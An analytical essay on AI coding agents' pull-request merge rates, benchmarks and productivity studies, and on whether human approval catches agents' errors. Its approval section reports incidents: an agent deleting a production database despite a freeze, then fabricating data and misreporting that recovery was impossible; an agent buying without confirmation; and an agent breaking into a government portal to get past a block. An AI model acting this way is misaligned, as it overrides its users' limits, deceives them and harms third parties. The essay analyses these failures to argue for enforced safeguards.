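A company can avoid leaked answers by testing agents on its own code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test built from 65 pull requests that the data company's engineers had merged. Nearly all came from a codebase with 17 million lines, not counting tests. In Snowflake's own experimental harness, Claude Opus 5 solved 62 of the 65 at least once in three attempts. Its pass rate was about the same in three other harnesses, including Claude Code and Cursor, but Snowflake's cost the least. Changes involving both Java and C++ code passed in 55% of trials, against 80% for Java alone. Hidden tests decided what passed, so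 a human reviewer might still have rejected some of the changes that did.

### Five tools, five merge rates

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025), the first large comparison with human work, matched 567 GitHub pull requests labelled as written with Claude Code to 567 ordinary ones by the same developers in the same 157 projects. The Claude Code pull requests dated from between the tool's release on 24 February 2025 and the end of April. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them and 91.0% of the others.

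Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of Claude Code's and 58.5% of the human ones needed no further changes. So maintainers accepted about 46% of all Claude Code's pull requests as submitted, compared with 53% of all human ones. Nearly half of developers' revisions to Claude Code's work fixed bugs.

That is a small gap for a tool in its first weeks, but it doesn't measure Claude Code working alone. Farrag (2026) notes in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* that many agent pull requests come from the account of a developer who regularly works on the project. That developer has probably looked at the change and thought it worth submitting. Attempts the developer threw away never reached GitHub.

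*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five agents in projects with more than 100 stars (public bookmarks that indicate popularity). Maintainers merged 71.5% of them. OpenAI's Codex wrote almost two-thirds of the sample and had by far the highest merge rate. The other four agents had a combined rate of 51%.

The ranking also depends on which pull requests a study includes. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, started from the same dataset but kept only pull requests that had been merged or closed, had at least one comment from a person, and belonged to projects with at least 500 stars. The rates in the right-hand column come from their counts.

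| Agent | Merged, all 33,596 pull requests | Merged, 9,799 decided pull requests with a human comment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% |
| All five | 71.5% | 63.1% |

Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 40 percentage points to 12, so much of the original gap may have little to do with code quality. When a tool opens a pull request probably matters. Some set-ups show the user a finished change first, so the user can discard a bad one without leaving a public record. In others, the agent opens a draft pull request itself, and if it does so before anyone has looked at the work, its failures stay on the public record. The merge rates don't correct for this difference.

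Similar choices help explain why Claude Code's merge rate is 84% in one study and 59% in another. The first study, by Watanabe and colleagues, left out pull requests that were still open, included less popular projects, and kept only developers who had also submitted work of their own to the same project.

The merge rate also varies with the type of task. Ehsani and colleagues found that maintainers merged 84% of agents' changes to documentation, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of attempts to make a program faster. This doesn't explain the gap between tools, because maintainers merged 82% of Codex's bug fixes but 42% of Copilot's.

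Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger, but the difference is modest. In a random pair of one merged and one unmerged pull request, the chance that the unmerged one changes more lines is 17 percentage points higher than the chance that it changes fewer. Failed automatic checks matter more. Each additional failure lowers the odds of a merge by about 15%, which would reduce a 71.5% chance to about 68%.

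### Why maintainers say no

Most rejections don't clearly reflect the quality of the code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and could still open 562. No person had responded meaningfully to 228 of these. Another 142 duplicated work in another pull request, and 99 failed the project's automatic checks. Reviewers called the change incorrect or incomplete in only 34 cases.

Watanabe and colleagues found no explanation for 59 of the 92 rejected Claude Code pull requests. One developer closed a pull request because it contained made-up material and broke the user interface. Developers cited general distrust of AI-written code in only one case.

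Peralta and colleagues read 353 rejections and attributed 35.7% to a clear failure by the agent and 31.2% to the project's circumstances, such as a duplicate or a test submission. They found no evidence either way for the other 33.1%. If the same shares apply to all 3,620 rejections in their data, the agent was at fault in at least 13% of all the pull requests. Counting every unexplained rejection as the agent's fault gives an upper limit of 25%. The overall rejection rate of 37% therefore overstates how often the agents failed.

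A low merge rate can be a sign of sensible use. If a programmer has three agents try to fix the same bug and merges only the best attempt, the merge rate is 33% even though the bug is fixed.

Reviewers' comments also offer some evidence on Aschenbrenner's idea that a model mainly lacks the knowledge of the company that a new hire picks up. Farrag examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the proposed change, such as a function the agent could have reused. The odds of such a comment were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern, so the study does not firmly show that agents need to be told about existing code more than people do. However, many of the agents were working for developers who already knew the code and could have told them where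 to look.

Two studies that Farrag cites found that files explaining a project to an agent barely changed success on benchmarks while raising costs, and that adding one increased the merge rate in some projects but lowered it in others.

### What a merge doesn't show

A maintainer can merge a change without reading it. Of the 364 merged pull requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, 79.1% showed no sign that a reviewer had asked for or made any change. Only one of 167 Codex pull requests showed such a sign, compared with 29 of 49 from Copilot. Some of the pull requests without one were presumably good enough as submitted, but the record doesn't show whether reviewers read them carefully and found nothing wrong or merged them without reading them. A 2026 study by Duma and colleagues found that most agent pull requests get no human review.

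Organisations that develop AI seem to be stricter. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed open-source projects from 224 of them. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, so a few very active people probably cause it. For contributors the paper classes as operators of agent fleets, the review rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%.

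*Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most direct test of merged code, identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster. In one of them, Devin rewrote a slow function in the scheduling software Cal.com and reported that it now took about 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds. One maintainer asked for a tighter limit in the speed test, and a second approved the change. The first maintainer merged it a little over an hour after Devin had opened the pull request, and nobody reported measuring the speed again.

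Qi and colleagues reran 30 other merged fixes. Eighteen delivered the claimed speed-up, three delivered a smaller one, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed how the program handles inputs its tests don't cover, which could matter more to a user than a missing speed-up.

With so few cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. Speed is also unusually hard to judge by reading code, so maintainers may judge ordinary bug fixes more accurately. On the other hand, the researchers chose only merged fixes that included test changes, and most of the agents' speed fixes didn't include any.

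Maintainers' choices had some relation to quality, since only six of 23 rejected fixes performed as claimed in a rougher version of the same check. But the project's history predicted a merge much better than the fix itself did. Projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests accepted 33% of the speed fixes, while those that had merged the most accepted 84%. Fixes with tests were merged no more often than fixes without them. A merge rate therefore partly measures how much a project's maintainers already trust agents.

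Qi and colleagues also cite Cynthia and colleagues, who studied 1,210 merged bug fixes and found that a merge is a poor indicator of the code's quality afterwards.

### Grading like a maintainer

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company that makes Devin, tries to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change, but it doesn't rely on busy maintainers' decisions. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks from the 36 projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They divided their requirements into blockers, which would stop a merge, and lesser points such as style. Ordinary tests check some requirements, and an AI judge checks others. The agent's own tests must also fail on the old code, because a test that passes while the bug is still there can't detect it.

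In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker, although ordinary tests of the program's output would not detect it.

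Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version in October, with 43% more blockers and larger changes. The new version emphasizes thoroughness more, such as finding a second copy of a bug that the request doesn't mention. If the invoicing firm's export of credit notes also dropped the last day of the month, a thorough agent would fix that too.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
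|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not given | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | not given | 32.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |

Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* gives the Fable figures, which are from November. The gain of almost 17 points from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is large for one release, and it suggests that the GitHub studies, which mostly used data from older models, understate what current agents can do.

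The 49.1% is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that clears them all scores the weighted share of requirements it meets, which can be below 100%. The share of changes that clear every blocker is therefore at least 49.1%. If those changes scored 80% on average, it would be 61%.

FrontierCode's standard is also higher than the one real projects apply. In 80% of the tasks, the model answer differs from the change the project merged, often because Cognition's reviewers had found subtle flaws in that change. In one case, an AI auditor found a security hole in the merged version. Some human pull requests that maintainers accepted would presumably fail FrontierCode too, so Fable 5.2's 49.1% isn't comparable with the 91% merge rate for people on GitHub. Cognition also has a commercial interest, since it sells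 a coding agent and the benchmark's main message is that existing tests miss what Cognition's customers need.

### More code, but how much more software?

Even good pull requests are useful only if they lead to better software or more of it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as they adopted three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Together, the three kinds of tool had the following effects.

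| Measure of output | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in coding activity, measured in commits, came with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the AI-assisted output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for missing human effort.

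A simplified version with one stage shows how strong this effect is. Let X be the amount of code, H the human effort on the next stage, and Y the finished output. If X and H carry equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

When code and human effort are both set to 1, output is 1. From there, doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

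The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find them.

The number of releases is an imperfect measure of finished work, because many teams publish on a schedule and may put more into each release. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where an office agent would do much of its programming.

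*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) fills part of that gap with a study of 802 developers at one business-software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and they had roughly done so ten months later. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when AI wrote about 90% of them.

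AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone, and their main estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests. That estimate is uncertain. The average effect over the whole period after adoption is 42% with their simplest method but 14% or 18% with two stricter ones, and neither lower figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use.

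The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total.

The company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code in April 2026. By the main estimate, AI accounts for about 14 of the 44 pull requests, so each extra pull request cost about $61, not counting staff time. That is cheap compared with a programmer's wages. But the company set no limit on AI spending, and much of its code was new. In code from before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only 12%, which could be due to chance.

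The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the firm coped mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality didn't visibly suffer. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests across the company. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but more pull requests with the same share of mistakes still means more mistakes. He and colleagues estimate that heavier use of AI raised the number of reverts per developer 1.4-fold while total pull requests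 rose 1.8-fold. Reverts also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and fewer people were now reading the code.

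## Does human approval catch an agent's wrong actions?

Human approval can catch an agent's mistakes, but only if the software holds the action until a person has reviewed it and that person is still paying attention. In three well-known failures from 2025 and 2026, nobody had the chance to reject the action. Most of the evidence on how people review AI output comes from doctors, who ignore or rewrite most of the replies that GPT-4 drafts for their patients but may also adopt its assessment of how urgent a case is.

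The forecasters relied on human approval as a check on agents. Gates promised that users would always make the final decisions, and the assistants in *AI 2027* ask before they buy anything.

### Three actions that nobody approved

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software startup community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he had told it not to change any code without permission. He had also declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. According to SFist (2025), it then made up reports and user data, and claimed that recovery was impossible.

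The approval rule existed only as a sentence in the agent's instructions. Nothing in the harness enforced it, and the delete command ran without Lemkin's consent. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the agent's apology for a "catastrophic failure on my part". Such apologies explain very little, because a language model can write a plausible confession to almost anything. If the harness had required Lemkin's approval for every deletion, Lemkin could have refused this one, whatever the model's reasons for attempting it.

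Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser, was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase. In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered, which required access to his grocery delivery accounts. Operator bought eggs for $31.43 without asking him to confirm, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*.

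OpenAI told The Washington Post that Operator occasionally failed to ask for confirmation. It promised stricter requirements and better detection of ambiguous cases in which the model should ask. This suggests that the model itself decided when to ask, which is a weak design because the same error can cause both the wrong action and the failure to ask. A model that misreads "find" as "buy", for example, may also treat the purchase as already approved.

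In the third, more serious case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* describes the research as part of an internal test of the model's abilities. The agent tried to get data from a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the portal blocked access to some of it.

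Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's later email explaining what happened. The model found it could send commands to the server through the portal's public page without logging in. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and the Australian government called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

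As far as OpenAI and the government have disclosed, no person had to approve the agent's actions. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Only the portal blocked it, and the agent found a way around that.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company emailed the Australian agency on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation will also examine why the government's own systems failed to detect the intrusion.

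No company can have people approve every action in billions of runs. A rule like Operator's might not have helped either. Purchases and emails are easy to list in advance as actions that need permission, but this agent was looking something up on a website, which research agents do routinely.

No person looked at the wrong action and accepted it in any of these cases, so they are poor evidence that human reviewers fail. They better support putting the approval rule in the harness, where the model can't skip it, and giving an agent only the access it needs.

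### When is a review worth its cost?

A review costs something every time, but it saves something only when there is a mistake to catch. It pays when

c < e × d × L

where c is the cost of one review, e is the share of actions that are wrong, d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches, and L is the average loss from a wrong action that goes through.

Suppose an employee who costs $30 an hour spends one minute on each review and catches 80% of errors, so each review costs 50 cents. At GPT-4's side-effect rate of 26% in WorkBench's simulated office, reviewing pays if the average wrong action costs more than about $2.40. At Claude Fable 5's rate of 1.9%, the average wrong action has to cost more than about $33. A wrong calendar entry rarely costs that much, but a refund to the wrong customer easily could.

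These break-even figures are also the cost of catching each mistake. Reviewing 1,000 actions costs $500 and catches 208 of GPT-4's 260 wrong actions, or about 15 of Fable 5's 19.

The calculation assumes that reviewers stay equally alert as mistakes become rarer, which is doubtful. If an employee reviews 100 of Fable 5's actions a day, about two will be mistakes, so clicking "accept" without reading will be right 98% of the time. If one mistake in ten is serious, a serious one will appear about once a working week. The table shows how the break-even loss rises if a one-minute review catches fewer errors.

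| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Break-even loss at a 26% error rate | Break-even loss at a 1.9% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $2.40 | $33 |
| 40% | $4.80 | $66 |
| 20% | $9.60 | $132 |

Bored reviewers also work faster. A six-second glance at an action costs 5 cents. If that glance catches 20% of mistakes, the break-even loss at the lower error rate is about $13, so skimming costs less per mistake caught than careful reading. But four in five mistakes still get through, and a manager who sees an approval on every action may believe that far fewer do.

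The average loss also doesn't show how much losses vary between actions. If an assistant takes 1,000 actions at the 1.9% error rate, a mistake might cost $2 in 900 of them and $200 in the other 100, which send money or messages to customers. If the reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, reviewing everything costs $500 and prevents about $331 of losses. Reviewing only the 100 costly actions costs $50 and prevents $304. The reviewer also has a tenth as many screens to read, which should make it easier to stay alert.

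This is the main argument for holding only the actions that a company can't undo. With a reversible mistake, the company loses only the time it takes someone to notice it and restore the old version, so L is usually small. But people have to know they can reverse it. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that also undoes changes to the database. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent when it said the deletion was permanent.

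The formula leaves out some drawbacks of approval, such as delays and good actions that a reviewer wrongly rejects. It also includes only the company's own losses. The Medicare breach, for example, caused OpenAI some embarrassment, but Australian officials had to investigate their server.

### Doctors and GPT-4's drafts

Epic, which makes medical records software, has used GPT-4 since 2023 to draft replies to patients' messages to their doctors. A clinician can edit the draft and send it, or write a new reply. Most of the forecasts described this arrangement, which Epic uses in a setting where a bad reply can be fatal.

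In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists answered questions from 100 invented cancer patients, first on their own and then by editing replies drafted by GPT-4. They judged that a draft risked severe harm in 7.1% of their 156 assessments, and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and few got medical facts wrong.

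Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were acceptable without editing, so a reviewer sees mostly good replies with a few dangerous ones among them. Reviewing them is clearly worth it. If a one-minute review costs $2.50 of a doctor's time and catches 80% of the harmful drafts, it breaks even when a harmful draft would cause a loss of about $44, far below the cost of a patient who should have gone to hospital and didn't.

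GPT-4's drafts also changed what the doctors wrote. The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited versions 160, so editing shortened the drafts by only about 5%. When they wrote without a draft, doctors were more likely than GPT-4 to tell the patient to come in, or to say what they would do next. Their edited replies were much closer in content to the drafts than to the replies they had written alone.

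Agreement between doctors also rose, from 0.10 for their own replies to 0.52 for the edited ones, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This could be good for patients, since those with the same problem should probably get similar advice, but if a draft misses the urgency of a case, several doctors may now miss it too. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors sometimes adopted GPT-4's assessment instead of using its words to express their own, and warn that people become less vigilant as they come to trust such a system.

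This was a simulation with six doctors, and the researchers had asked them to start from the draft. Real clinics look quite different.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses to patient messages* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, seven of them in working record systems. In the pilots that reported how often clinicians used the drafts, they used at most 20% on average. In one of these pilots, clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also reports a nearly universal need to edit drafts before sending them.

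The low usage rate shows that those clinicians didn't approve every draft, but it doesn't show that they caught the dangerous ones. To find that out, a hospital would have to plant known errors in some drafts and count how many of those drafts the doctors send.

AI-drafted replies to patients can give a false impression of how carefully a doctor checked them. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard notice used at the University of California San Diego, which stated that the named doctor had "reviewed and edited" the message. The system added the notice by default, and in one of the paper's examples it already appears at the end of the unedited draft. A patient can therefore tell from the notice which button the doctor pressed, but not how carefully the doctor checked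 the reply.

In one example from the same study, review worked well. A draft suggested that a patient with elbow pain might need an X-ray or physical therapy. The physician kept the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without an injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination first.

### Do the drafts save doctors any time?

Tai-Seale and colleagues compared 52 physicians who got the drafts with 70 who didn't, across 10,679 replies. With drafts, physicians spent 21.8% longer reading before they started to reply, presumably because they had to read the draft as well as the patient's message. The time they spent writing didn't change significantly, and their replies were 17.9% longer. In the group that got drafts first, median reading time rose by only five seconds a message, from 26 to 31.

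A later study in New York was slightly more favourable. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per response. But *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) notes that the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that were never answered.

Glancing at unneeded drafts could cancel the time saved by useful ones. Of 100 messages, 20 get a reply. If clinicians use the draft for a fifth of those, they save about 80 seconds in total. They would lose that time if they spent one second on each of the 80 unneeded drafts. Changing the software around the model so that it drafts replies only to messages that need one would help more here than a better model.

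Doctors often like the drafts even so. In one pilot with 162 clinicians, included in Hu and colleagues' review, time spent on messages didn't change, but workload and exhaustion scores fell. Editing a kind, slightly wordy draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch. In a small simulation with retina specialists, replies by an expert working with AI were also rated higher for quality than those by experts or AI alone.

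How much editing a draft needs depends on who is editing. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with expert clinicians' replies, sentence by sentence. The data came from 146,000 conversations at a large rural health system, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). With no special preparation, three small models produced drafts that covered 26% of what the clinician wanted to say, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinician's reply. Training the models on earlier conversations raised a score combining these two measures from 0.10 to 0.14 out of 1.

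Those numbers make the problem look worse than it is. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and a reply can be good without matching one particular doctor's. The poor agreement among the oncologists in Chen and colleagues' study suggests that doctors' replies wouldn't match each other well either. The finding that the models were weak at asking patients for more information is more useful, because a missing question is hard for a reviewer to notice.

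Stronger models seem to need less correction. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing where each reply came from. Epic's drafts scored 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while replies from systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.27 and 4.39. On a four-point scale of editing effort, where lower is better, Epic's drafts scored 2.38 and the other two systems scored 1.46 and 1.41. The researchers didn't measure editing time, and they caution that they haven't established clinical safety.

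Better drafts should save time, but they remove the reason doctors in the early pilots read so carefully. A clinician who has to rewrite most drafts will probably notice one that misses an emergency. It is much less clear that the same clinician would notice it after fifty good drafts in a row, and we can't tell from the GPT-4 pilots.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot and the time spent on email

Office workers have had better results than doctors. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. Half of the 7,137 workers got Microsoft 365 Copilot, which could summarise email threads, flag messages that needed an answer and draft replies on request.

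Before the trial, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Access to Copilot cut that by 1.3 hours, or 11%. The researchers estimate that workers who used it in at least half of the weeks saved 3.6 hours, or 31%. They replied to about as many conversations as before and about as quickly. Time in meetings didn't change.

The 1.3-hour estimate is safer because it comes from comparing everyone who was offered Copilot with everyone who wasn't. The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users saved some too.

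The study's measure of email time may also slightly overstate how much time Copilot saved. The researchers ended a session only after a worker had gone 15 minutes without opening another email, so shorter gaps counted as email time. Copilot users did their email in fewer, longer blocks, and fewer such gaps would lower the total even if the reading and writing took just as long. Three of the study's four authors work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

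Still, this is a large randomised trial, and the effect appeared in the first month and lasted. It shows that an assistant can save a useful amount of time without sending anything on its own. Similar drafts did very little for doctors, perhaps because the doctors hadn't requested them, whereas the office workers asked Copilot for a draft when they wanted one. Much of the office workers' time saving may also come from summaries, which reduce how much people have to read.

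The trial did not measure whether people caught Copilot's mistakes, because the researchers couldn't see the content of any message. They would have counted a worker who sent bad drafts without reading them as saving time.

### What do current products ask before doing?

OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck. In OpenAI's early design, it was also meant to ask before completing anything important. Futurism questioned the point of a $200-a-month agent that needs this much supervision. That complaint is fair for ordering ice cream, where checking the order takes nearly as long as placing it, but much weaker for a job in which the agent works for an hour and asks one question at the end.

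ChatGPT's later agent mode kept the rule of asking permission before actions with real-world consequences, such as buying something or sending an email, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. OpenAI also trained it to refuse high-risk tasks such as bank transfers. Anthropic's Claude Cowork similarly asks before significant actions. But if the model decides which actions are significant, the user depends on the same judgement that failed in the egg purchase. Telling a model when to ask doesn't reliably help. In OpenAI's office tests, such instructions made GPT-5.6 Sol more careful with data but barely changed GPT-6 Astra.

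By 2026 some products let the user decide in advance which actions need approval. ChatGPT Work, for example, can send updates to colleagues without the user reviewing them, unless the user has asked to approve that step. This lets an agent work overnight without waiting for approval. But the user then has to anticipate the risk while setting up the task, before seeing what the agent would do.

Default settings show how much autonomy the developer recommends. Companies may allow more or less, and the few cases with figures or a history suggest that they allow more. OpenAI gave its own sales assistant more freedom once staff trusted it, and at the software firm that doubled its pull requests, people came to review a smaller share of the code. These companies are keen on AI, so others may be moving more slowly.

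How far a company lets an assistant act without approval probably depends more on its managers than on the work. In the Copilot trial, an average of 38% of the workers given a licence used the assistant each week, according to *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025). At the firm with the lowest use, workers used it in 6.3% of weeks, and at the firm with the highest, 75%. A worker's firm explained 26% of the variation in use, while the worker's earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 12%. Using an assistant isn't the same as letting it act alone, but approval settings probably vary at least as much between firms.

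### Does approval become a formality?

Arithmetic alone provides a good argument for doubting the value of approval. As agents improve, each review catches fewer errors on average, and reviewers have less reason to concentrate. Eventually, approval may serve mainly to settle who takes the blame. An employee who approves 100 actions a day and misses one error has formally accepted it, even if the company allowed only a minute to check an hour of the agent's work.

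Reviewers also depend on what the screen shows them. Replit's agent produced false reports after deleting the database, and an approval screen that displays the agent's own summary could mislead reviewers in the same way. The harness should instead show the actual tool call, with the recipient, the amount and the lines that will change.

Some harmful actions are never shown to a person for approval. The EchoLeak prompt injection, for example, could leak data without sending an email that someone could have refused. Only technical limits on what the agent can read and where it can connect will stop that kind of leak.

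Clinicians rejected most of GPT-4's drafts, which is reasonable evidence against the claim that people approve whatever a machine gives them. But the drafts were often poor, and the clinicians were experts with a legal duty to their patients. Neither condition applies to a tired employee clearing a queue of well-written emails. This suggests that human approval works while an agent is visibly unreliable, but needs to be supplemented with other checks once the agent's errors are harder to see.

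Approvals can serve as a temporary test of an agent's error rate. If a reviewer checks n actions of the same kind and finds no mistakes, the rate of mistakes the reviewer can detect is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the true error rate is below about 3/(0.8n), with the same confidence. When a mistake costs $200, a 50-cent review by this reviewer costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below about 0.3%. Showing that the rate is that low would take around 1,200 reviews in a row that find no mistakes.

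A busy support team could reach that point in a few weeks for one type of request, and should start again when the model or the harness changes. It also needs to confirm that its reviewers catch 80% of errors. Planting a few deliberate errors each week would measure that and give reviewers a reason to keep reading.

It isn't sensible to let an agent delete a live database unattended, however many past reviews found no errors, because even a rare mistake could destroy the company. The harness should require approval for such actions every time, and the agent probably shouldn't have permission to take them at all.

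In the invented complaint about missing invoices, the firm could let the agent search and edit a separate copy of the code freely, but hold the pull request and the reply for approval. An employee who sees the customer's name next to the recipient's address has a good chance of noticing a mismatch. But the same employee could easily approve a friendly, accurate reply that never mentions the accountant who has already filed the wrong figures. To catch that omission, the employee has to reread the complaint, so the approval screen should show it beside the draft reply.
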